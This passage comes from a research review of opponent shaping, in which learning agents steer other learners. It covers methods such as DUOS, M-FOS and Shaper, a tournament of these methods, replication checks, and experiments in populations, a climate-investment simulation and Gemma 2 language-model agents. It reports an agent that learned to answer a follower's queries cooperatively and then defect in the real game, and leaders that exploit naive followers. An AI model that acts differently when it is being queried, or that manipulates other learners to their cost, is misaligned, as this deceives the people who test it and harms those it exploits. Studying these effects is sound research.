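where *G* is a weighted sum of the leader's later returns, σ is the size of the noise (0.3), and *b* is the average *G* in three other lifetimes that began with the same policies. If the noise raised the log-odds of cooperating and the leader then did better than in those lifetimes, the rule learns to propose a higher value. This is a likelihood-ratio gradient, the same device that underlies policy gradients. It differentiates only the meta-network, so it avoids the exploding derivatives that come from differentiating through long chains of updates.

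Training lifetimes last 100 matches. The opponent is a copy of the leader in 40% of them, a naive learner in another 40%, and a player that nearly always takes the same action in the rest. Six further rounds of training add opponents that Lee and colleagues optimised to exploit the rule. When the leader plays a copy of itself, training credits both with the average of their returns. This shared reward partly explains DUOS's cooperation with itself, so that cooperation is weaker evidence than M-FOS's that self-interested leaders will learn to cooperate. In tournaments against other shaping methods, the finished rule had the highest normalised mean score across the games tested.

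The table compares what the leaders use once training is over.

| Method | What the leader observes | What carries over between episodes | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, matrix games | both policies | both policies, as the next input | PPO or genetic algorithm |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | the last batch of episodes | a summary vector | PPO |
| Good Shepherd | the previous round | a fixed policy | differentiation or evolution strategies |
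| Shaper | its own experience | memory | evolution strategies |
| Meta-MAPG | the episodes played | updated parameters | differentiation through updates |
| COALA-PG | its own experience | memory | policy gradient |
| Weis and colleagues | the current episode | nothing | actor-critic or predictive model |
| DUOS | its own experience and payoffs | an updated policy and the rule's memory | likelihood-ratio gradient |

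### Followers that adapt fully

Finding a Stackelberg equilibrium requires followers that have finished learning. Gerstgrasser and Parkes treat any method of computing the followers' best response as an oracle, which takes a leader policy and returns the followers' equilibrium. The oracle can be a learning algorithm run to convergence or a faster method. The two conditions from earlier then require the oracle to supply a best response to every leader policy and the leader to be scored only on play against that response.

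These conditions describe the right target, but they don't guarantee that a leader will reach it. Training can fail if the followers best-respond immediately, without the leader observing this, and the leader is trained on the play that follows. In the two-firm market, the follower responds to the leader's average output, not to the random variations from which the leader learns, so the leader follows its naive gradient and ends up at the naive outcome of 4 units.

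Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove a stronger failure in a modified prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader defects | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

Both players remember only the other's last move. The leader's best policy is tit-for-tat, which makes the follower cooperate and earns the leader 0 per round. If the leader's policy doesn't punish defection and reward cooperation in this way, the follower does best by defecting every time.

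While the leader plays tit-for-tat, the follower never defects, so the leader gets no experience of retaliating. It sees defections only when it plays some other policy. The follower then defects again whatever the leader does, and the leader earns −2 by cooperating and −3 by retaliating. Forgiving earns more whenever the leader sees a defection, so both Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation, and policy gradients move the leader away from tit-for-tat, whatever the learning rate.

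A leader can steer other learners without differentiating through their updates if their adaptation is made part of the leader's episode. Before play begins, an oracle that finds the followers' best response queries the leader's policy for its actions in various situations, and the leader receives no reward for these actions. If the followers are learners, the queries are the episodes in which they learn. The followers then play their best response. When the leader responds to a query about defection by retaliating, the followers cooperate throughout the play that follows, so ordinary reinforcement learning can credit that response with the reward from cooperation.

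Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that this turns the leader's problem into a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard setting for single-agent reinforcement learning. In such a process, what happens next depends only on the agent's action and the current state, which the agent may only partly observe. If the followers adapt where the leader can't observe them, their behaviour changes without any action by the leader, which breaks that condition. The construction works for any oracle that learns about the leader only through such queries, which excludes an oracle that reads the leader's network weights.

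Experiments in the prisoner's dilemma agree with the proof. When the questions were hidden from the leader, it failed to learn with every algorithm and learning rate tried, except with evolution strategies. These succeeded because they score a whole policy by its total return, without assigning credit to individual actions.

The leader also has to act in the real game the same way it answered the follower's questions. Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave one leader a signal that showed whether it was being questioned or playing the real game. It learned to answer like a tit-for-tat player and then always defect in the real game, so the follower cooperated and lost. Even a step counter could let a leader tell the two apart.

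### Which systems meet the conditions?

Gerstgrasser and Parkes find that the Good Shepherd breaks the second condition, because its leader receives returns while the followers are still learning. They also find that the AI Economist doesn't train followers to convergence. The systems they list as meeting both conditions include one by Brero and colleagues, in which the followers use Q-learning within the leader's episode.

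How much the second condition matters depends on how fast the followers learn. Suppose the leader in the two-firm market fixes its output for a lifetime to maximise its average profit, while the follower starts at 4 units and learns with a step size of 0.25. The leader's best output is 5.33 for a lifetime of 10 episodes and 5.85 for 50, close to the Stackelberg output of 6. If the follower's step size is 0.01, the best output over 50 episodes is only 4.45, because most of the follower's reaction comes too late to affect the leader's average profit much.

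Counting rewards from the learning phase can also change which outcome the leader aims for. Gerstgrasser and Parkes altered the restaurant game so that the follower gained very little at the leader's preferred restaurant and was slow to learn to go there. A leader whose score included the learning phase no longer found the equilibrium reliably, and when the penalty for failing to meet was large enough, it consistently chose the other restaurant. Counting the learning phase may still be right for a leader whose followers really are slow. Balaguer and colleagues had human participants in mind, and people need time to adjust. M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG also count whole lifetimes on purpose.

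One shortcut is to let followers continue from their last policy whenever the leader's policy changes, instead of learning from scratch. In the restaurant game, this could leave both players stuck at the follower's preferred restaurant.

### Followers trained to adapt quickly

Retraining the followers for every leader policy takes up most of the computation. Gerstgrasser and Parkes avoid this retraining by training one follower in advance against thousands of random leaders. At the start of each episode, this follower is given the leader's actions in a fixed set of situations, such as after a defection, and it learns to best-respond to any set of these actions. The leader then trains against this follower, which needs no further learning.

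In the twelve matrix games, the leader achieved a return at or near the best possible after about 50,000 rounds of play, including the follower's training. With followers that used Q-learning, training took at least 500,000 rounds, and in most of the harder games it hadn't finished after 2 million. Gerstgrasser and Parkes also compare their 50,000 rounds with 1.28 billion for the Good Shepherd trained by evolution strategies. This comparison is less informative because that figure covers the full training run, and without published learning curves it is unclear how early the leader found its final policy.

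To check that the follower really was best-responding, they froze the leader and trained the follower against it for longer. The follower didn't improve.

They then applied the method to a two-player version of the Atari game *Space Invaders*. Only the first player receives bullets, and it can fire them or sell them to the second, which earns ten times as much for each alien it hits. The best policy is to charge nearly what a bullet is worth to the buyer when the seller leads, and to refuse to pay much more than the bullet is worth to the seller when the buyer leads. The leader learned the best policy in both roles, so whichever player led kept most of the gains from trade.

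The approach works only if a few questions are enough to describe the leader. Five answers describe a memory-one policy completely, and a price describes an offer to sell. A policy that responds to camera images or to a long history can't be summarised so easily. The follower would have to use experience to infer what it needs to know about the leader, as the agents of Weis and colleagues do.

### What trial and error costs

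Leaders that learn by trial and error don't need second derivatives, and their memory use doesn't grow with every follower update they anticipate. They can also learn to steer followers whose learning algorithms aren't differentiable. But they need to train against a very large number of followers. In each generation of M-FOS's genetic algorithm, Lu and colleagues scored 2,048 candidate leaders in batches of 128 games, each running for 100 follower updates. Meulemans and colleagues trained COALA-PG in the prisoner's dilemma for 3,000 iterations, with 128 opponents in each. LOLA has no such training phase and can start on a new game immediately if it has the derivatives.

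Model-free methods also need more access to the follower than their name suggests. The leader never observes the follower's learning rule, but whoever trains the leader must be able to restart that rule and run it many times. This is easy with simulated learners and usually impossible with a rival firm or a population of taxpayers. After training, a Shaper, COALA-PG or DUOS leader can face a follower whose parameters and rewards it can't observe, but it learned its policy from the followers it trained with.

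These leaders may therefore do badly against unfamiliar followers. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each type of opponent, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would do against a learner it had never met. The mixed groups in COALA-PG and in the work of Weis and colleagues give a leader broader experience, and in both cases removing the mixture led to mutual defection. DUOS broadens that experience the most by adding opponents trained to defeat the leader, although these too cover only the weaknesses that their training happened to find.

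## Who gains when one agent leads, and do the results hold up?

We can't tell from a leader's return alone whether leading helped or harmed the follower. Compared with naive learning, both agents may gain about equally by cooperating, the leader may take most of the gain but still leave the follower better off, or the leader may exploit the follower, gaining at its expense.

In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, their learned update rule, DUOS, produced all of these outcomes, depending on its partner. In their version, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Two naive learners mostly defect, so they earn little more than 1 each.

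| Pair | First agent's reward per round | Second agent's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS and a copy | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| DUOS and LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS and a naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |

Copies of DUOS cooperate with each other. DUOS and LOLA both do much better than naive pairs, and LOLA earns slightly more than DUOS. The naive learner earns less than the 1 per round it could guarantee by always defecting.

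Who gains depends as much on the game as on the partner. Khan and colleagues tested their method, Shaper, against naive learners in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards between −3 and 0. Shaper averaged −0.1 and the learner −2.8, compared with −2 each when two naive learners play each other. In the version played on a map, however, Shaper and the learner each earned about four times as much as two naive learners do.

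Shaper steers the learner differently on the map, where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. The mix an agent holds sets its probability of cooperating when the two meet. During the first 20 episodes, Shaper picks up almost all the coins, especially the defect coins, which leaves the learner with cooperate coins. The learner is rewarded when it uses them and learns to look for more. By the end, about 60% of the learner's coins and 40% of Shaper's are cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for naive pairs.

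### The tournament

Nine methods played the prisoner's dilemma, seven played matching pennies, Chicken and Stag Hunt, and five played Coin Game. In the matrix games, each pairing played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match and learning between matches. Some methods received much more information than others, so they didn't compete on equal terms.

| Method | Information during play in the matrix games |
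|---|---|
| DUOS | its own payoffs and the record of play |
| Shaper, COALA-PG | the record of play |
| M-FOS | both players' policies |
| M-FOS, history version | its own policy and the moves of the last match |
| Naive learner | the other player's policy |
| LOLA and POLA with fitted models | the other player's moves and both payoff matrices |
| Reciprocator | the other player's policy and payoffs, plus 2,048 practice matches per update |

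Reciprocator, which has not come up before, shapes others by adding a term to its own reward that depends on the other agent's returns.

A method's score is its average reward per round, weighting every opponent equally and excluding play against itself. For the overall ranking, Lee and colleagues rescaled each game so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged the five games. DUOS played Chicken and Stag Hunt with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

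| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game (per step) | Rescaled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 3.42 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Shaper | 1.94 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 3.58 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 3.67 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | −0.20 | 1.53 | 3.34 | −0.29 | 0.39 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | −0.08 | 1.49 | 3.55 | – | – |
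| POLA | 1.79 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 3.60 | – | – |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | – | 1.56 | 2.76 | −0.56 | – |
| M-FOS, history version | 1.73 | 0.04 | – | – | – | – |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 | – | – | – | – | – |

DUOS's first place overall depends on the game of Chicken. All seven entrants scored within 0.22 of one another there, and rescaling stretched that range to run from 0 to 1, which increased DUOS's lead over Shaper from 0.17 to 0.80. Without Chicken, Shaper would lead with a rescaled mean of 0.88 to DUOS's 0.81. DUOS also scored slightly below the naive learner in Chicken, so its result there is poor evidence of successful shaping.

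The prisoner's dilemma result holds up better. Much of DUOS's score there comes from exploiting the naive learner, but DUOS still comes first without that opponent, with 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83. It finished first despite earning less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. In Stag Hunt, it earned more than each of its opponents but finished fifth. An agent can earn more than its partner in that game only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, which gives up the larger reward for hunting stag together.

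### Did the leader change what the follower learned?

In the last of their 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. A fixed policy might be enough to produce a high score like this. A leader that plays tit-for-tat throughout also teaches a naive learner to cooperate, and DUOS's final policy might have done the same if used from the start.

To check, Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with the policy DUOS had reached by match 50, keeping it fixed from the first match. The naive learner started from the same policy as before, but cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds in the last match, and DUOS's reward in that match fell from 4.39 to 1.37. All five trained versions of DUOS gave the same result. The learner had therefore cooperated because of the policies DUOS played earlier, not the final one, as one would expect if DUOS was shaping its learning.

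The test doesn't show that the leader had to keep changing its policy, because one of DUOS's earlier policies, held fixed, might also have taught the learner to cooperate. Holding it fixed would, however, have kept DUOS from exploiting the learner later. The test also used only one type of follower, which takes exact gradient steps and has access to DUOS's current policy. But this follower learned faster than any DUOS had trained with, so DUOS wasn't just repeating a routine tuned to one learning speed.

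DUOS behaves differently when it plays a copy of itself. Two copies both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% at the end, even when they came from separate training runs. DUOS isn't told whom it is facing, so the difference must come from how the other player behaves. The reward that copies shared in training also helps explain their cooperation.

### What Coin Game can and can't test

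In Coin Game, DUOS doesn't shape the other player's learning. Its rule for this game can only multiply an ordinary policy gradient step by a number between −1 and 1, set separately for each combination of coins the players last picked up. After training, every multiplier was between 0.99 and 1, so DUOS was effectively a plain policy gradient learner. Lee and colleagues think this probably happened because the form of the rule is restricted.

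In Coin Game, it nevertheless earned 0.23 per step, while the naive learner, which used PPO, earned −0.22. One learner can evidently earn far more than its opponent without shaping it, so a high score in Coin Game is weak evidence of shaping.

Khan and colleagues also found that a leader that has already learned to move around the grid can reach every coin before a new follower does. The follower then earns and learns little, and the scores look like exploitation even though the leader has only kept it from practising. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that a new follower can learn against an experienced naive player, and they found that showing each agent the grid from its own position helped.

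The other problem with Coin Game is that the current positions often show what the players just did. If both agents and a coin are on the same square, the agents have almost certainly just raced for the same coin, since only 0.12% of episodes begin that way. A leader without memory can therefore punish defection. In most social dilemmas it would have to remember the defection, so success in Coin Game doesn't show that a method can learn to reciprocate over longer periods.

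### Which results could another team reproduce?

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for the methods they wanted to enter. They wrote down nearly all the checks and pass marks in advance.

| Published result | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|
| LOLA, prisoner's dilemma | reproduced |
| POLA, prisoner's dilemma | reproduced |
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken | reproduced |
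| M-FOS, Coin Game | passed in 2 of 3 runs, with returns above the published ones |
| M-FOS trained for self-play, Coin Game | passed in 1 of 3 runs |
| Shaper, prisoner's dilemma | narrowly failed (2.97, pass mark 3.15) |
| Reciprocator, prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 8 runs with the published formula, 8 of 8 with the released code |
| COALA-PG against naive learners | reproduced |
| COALA-PG in a mixed group | failed (0.035, pass mark 0.5) |
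| LOQA, prisoner's dilemma | 1 of 3 runs with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the code's |
| Advantage Alignment, prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 6 runs |

They excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment from the tournament, so its rankings can't be used to compare those methods with the rest. The team had to rebuild the Advantage Alignment experiment because no code for it was available, and they tried two sets of payoffs because the original paper doesn't print them. The failures may come from a missing detail rather than from the method, but the published description wasn't enough for another team to reproduce the result.

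The failed replication of COALA-PG matters more for the question of who gains. In the original experiment, leaders that trained in a group with naive learners went on to cooperate with each other, which is some of the best evidence that selfish leaders can cooperate. Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct the method because no code was available, so they may have missed something. Weis and colleagues found a similar effect of mixed training with a different method, but some of them also worked on COALA-PG. A successful replication by an independent team would make both findings more convincing.

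### More than two agents

With more agents, each follower's reward depends less on the leader. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended Shaper to groups of three, four and five and compared it with LOLA and naive learning in four games. A lifetime lasted 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds, and they ran each experiment five times.

A single leader usually raised the group's total reward above what naive learners achieved, but the improvement shrank as the group grew. In each of the three-player games, Shaper exploited the other two players.

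A calculation with the payoffs of their prisoner's dilemma suggests why larger groups are harder to lead. As in the two-player game, a follower gains from cooperating only if this raises the leader's probability of cooperating by more than one half. With a single follower, the leader can raise that probability from 0 to 1 when the follower cooperates. If the leader instead responds in proportion to the number of cooperators, each of two followers raises the probability by one half and neither gains nor loses by cooperating. Each of three followers raises it by only a third, and so loses by cooperating.

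The leader could instead cooperate only when all the followers do. A follower's choice then affects the leader only when every other follower cooperates, which is rare at the start of training. If four followers each cooperate half the time, the other three all cooperate only one time in eight. All four then learn to defect before they can discover the reward for cooperating together.

Difficulty depends on the proportion of players who must contribute as well as on group size. In a game about a shared resource, every player receives 5 if enough of them each give up 3. Groups of four and five both need three contributors. Players choosing at random reach that threshold 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% in a group of five, so the larger group has the easier problem.

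Adding leaders helped in some games and hurt in others. In Snowdrift, where one player has to clear a road for everybody, several leaders coordinated to leave the work to a naive learner. Total reward in the prisoner's dilemma was highest when about a third of the players were leaders, and fell when leaders were in the majority because they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily. In Stag Hunt and the shared-resource game, where most players must cooperate, extra leaders generally didn't help. The exception was a group of three in which one leader cooperated and the other didn't. Souly and colleagues trained the leaders in fixed groups, so these results don't show how leaders that hadn't trained together would behave.

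### Populations of strangers

A leader that rarely meets the same follower twice can't benefit from having taught it. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, simulated this with 200,000 agents. At every step the simulation paired them at random for a single round, and each agent then updated its policy with either the naive gradient or LOLA's.

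In one Stag Hunt, an agent earns 1 for hunting hare, 0 for hunting the stag alone and *s* for hunting it with a partner. Populations of naive learners ended up hunting hare, while populations of LOLA agents all learned to hunt the stag. In mixed populations with *s* = 1.8, LOLA agents got the naive learners to hunt the stag only if more than 86% of the population were LOLA agents.

That share is large given how small a shift the population needs. Hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff if the partner does so with a probability above 1/*s*, which is 56% here, and the simulated populations started at an average of about 50%. At *s* = 2 the threshold is 50%, the same as the starting average, and the required share of LOLA agents falls to zero. A few leaders can therefore tip a population of strangers towards cooperation only if it is already very close to cooperating without them.

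LOLA also changed how varied the agents became. In rock-paper-scissors, naive learners split into three groups, each of which almost always played one move. LOLA agents all learned to mix the three moves equally, and they led the whole population to do the same even when 70% of it was naive.

In Hawk-Dove, two agents compete for food and do badly if both fight. A LOLA agent that learned by playing itself fought 70% of the time, more often than at the equilibrium, and earned less as a result. This "arrogant" behaviour, also seen in the tandem game, disappeared in the large population, where most agents came to fight almost always or yield almost always, and the population's average behaviour approached the equilibrium. Bouteiller and colleagues attribute this to the random pairing, so populations in which agents choose their partners might behave differently.

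### An investment game in which every agent shapes

The largest economic test of shaping in this group comes from Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*. They used InvestESG, a simulation of climate investment over 100 years. In its standard form, five companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. The yearly probability of a harmful event such as a drought is

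$$P_t=P_0+\frac{\mu t}{1+\lambda U_t}$$

where $U_t$ is what the companies have spent on mitigation so far, μ sets how fast the risk grows, and λ sets how much the spending helps. A company pays the whole cost of its own mitigation, but all companies share the benefit.

Whether this creates a dilemma depends on λ. If λ is very low, mitigation isn't worth its cost even to the companies as a group. If λ is high enough, a company gains by paying for mitigation even when no other company does. Duque and colleagues prove, in a simplified version of the simulation, that at some values in between, mitigation benefits the group but no company has a selfish reason to pay for it. The original settings didn't produce a clear dilemma, because outcomes hardly changed even when investors cared about almost nothing except sustainability, so the team multiplied λ by 70.

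With this change, agents trained with Advantage Alignment accumulated more total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents whose investors were rewarded for sustainability. They reduced climate risk to 0.48, the lowest level possible in the simulation, and spent less on mitigation than the PPO agents that reached the same level. They also spread capital more evenly among the companies. PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards stopped finding good solutions with more than two companies and two investors, whereas Advantage Alignment still found them with the largest groups tested.

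All the companies in this experiment share one set of parameters, all the investors share another, and both groups learn with Advantage Alignment. The result therefore concerns what happens when everyone adopts the method, rather than when one agent leads naive followers. It isn't an independent replication, since several members of the team also developed Advantage Alignment. The original λ was calibrated to estimates of the cost of limiting global warming to 1.5 °C, so multiplying it by 70 makes the simulation much less useful as a guide to climate policy.

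The proposed explanation for Advantage Alignment's success is that its critic lags behind the improving policy. The method weights the other agents' advantages by the sum of the agent's own past advantages, which should average zero if the critic is accurate. While the policy is improving, the critic underestimates returns, so recent results look better than expected and the sum is positive. The update then favours actions that help the others, as if the agent were partly maximising their rewards. This "cooperative bias" fades once the critic catches up.

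If that explanation is right, some of the cooperation comes from an estimation error rather than from reciprocity. The bias doesn't depend on how the other agents behave, so in early training it would help an exploiter as much as a cooperative partner.

### Language-model agents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tests whether one language model can steer another while both learn. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters, and chose each move by producing a single token. The follower updated with PPO after every 20-round episode, while the leader updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward across all of them. The leader's prompt also contained a running count of each outcome.

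After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average rewards per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Leader, follower |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with changed payoffs for the leader | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

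In Chicken, the leader only determined which agent swerved. Every naive pair also settled on one agent going straight and the other swerving, for rewards of 3 and 1. Naive learners averaged 2 because either agent could end up in either role. In the prisoner's dilemma, the follower did far worse than any naive learner. In matching pennies, it lost almost every round, though playing at random would have given it zero on average.

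Both cooperative results come from games in which mutual cooperation gave the leader its highest reward. In Stag Hunt, the best outcome is the same for both agents. In the changed prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the leader's reward for mutual cooperation until it exceeded the reward for exploiting the follower. These experiments show that a leader can teach cooperation when it benefits from it, but the leader exploited the follower when that brought a higher reward.

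The follower's initial level of cooperation made little difference. Followers that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time ended with rewards of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, so the most cooperative ones did slightly worse. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode didn't make it an effective leader, which suggests that the longer training horizon mattered. The agents couldn't communicate, and promises or threats might have changed the results in either direction.

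### When does steering become manipulation?

A tit-for-tat player also steers a naive learner, but few people would call that manipulation. The learner cooperates because cooperation is its best response to the policy it actually faces, and it would still cooperate if it had a perfect model of that policy.

The naive learner facing DUOS, by contrast, would have been better off if DUOS had never taught it to cooperate. By the last match, DUOS has largely withdrawn the reward for cooperating, but the learner still cooperates because its policy hasn't yet adapted. The reported figures imply that it earns about 0.6 per round in that match, when always defecting would guarantee it at least 1. Over its whole lifetime it earned 0.90, compared with 1.15 when it faced DUOS's final policy from the beginning.

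A follower could check for this kind of exploitation by comparing its recent rewards with the amount it can guarantee itself, and switch to the strategy that guarantees that amount if it is earning less. It would need to know only its own payoffs. This check would have caught DUOS and the language-model leader in the prisoner's dilemma, but it wouldn't catch extortion, where the follower is already playing its best response and still gets a poor deal. Learning faster or more accurately can't tell the follower whether that deal is acceptable, because that is a question of fairness.

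Lee and colleagues tested one defence by training DUOS against opponents optimised to exploit it. They measured its remaining weakness by training a new exploiter and comparing the exploiter's return with that of a simple reference strategy, which was random play in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, the exploiter's advantage fell from 0.376 to 0.144, and DUOS went from beating three of its six tournament opponents to beating all six. In the prisoner's dilemma, the advantage fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, which could be chance. This training protects the leader but not the naive learners that DUOS exploits.

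The tournament also suggests that agents are safer if they shape others too. Against DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA earned 2.76 per round and Shaper 2.13, while the naive learner earned 0.90. But two leaders can protect themselves from each other and still both do badly. M-FOS and Shaper earned only 1.42 and 1.35 against each other. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma played on a map, Khan and colleagues found that Shaper and M-FOS earned 7.32 and 5.08 against each other, far less than either earned against a naive learner.

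Resisting exploitation can lower an agent's own reward. In Chicken, M-FOS nearly always goes straight. The version of DUOS trained on the prisoner's dilemma doesn't swerve either, so the two keep crashing, and DUOS earns 0.11 per round while M-FOS earns 0.30. When Lee and colleagues trained DUOS on Chicken itself, it learned to swerve and earned 0.98 against M-FOS, which earned 3.87. DUOS therefore earned about nine times as much with the version that is far more exploitable by their measure.
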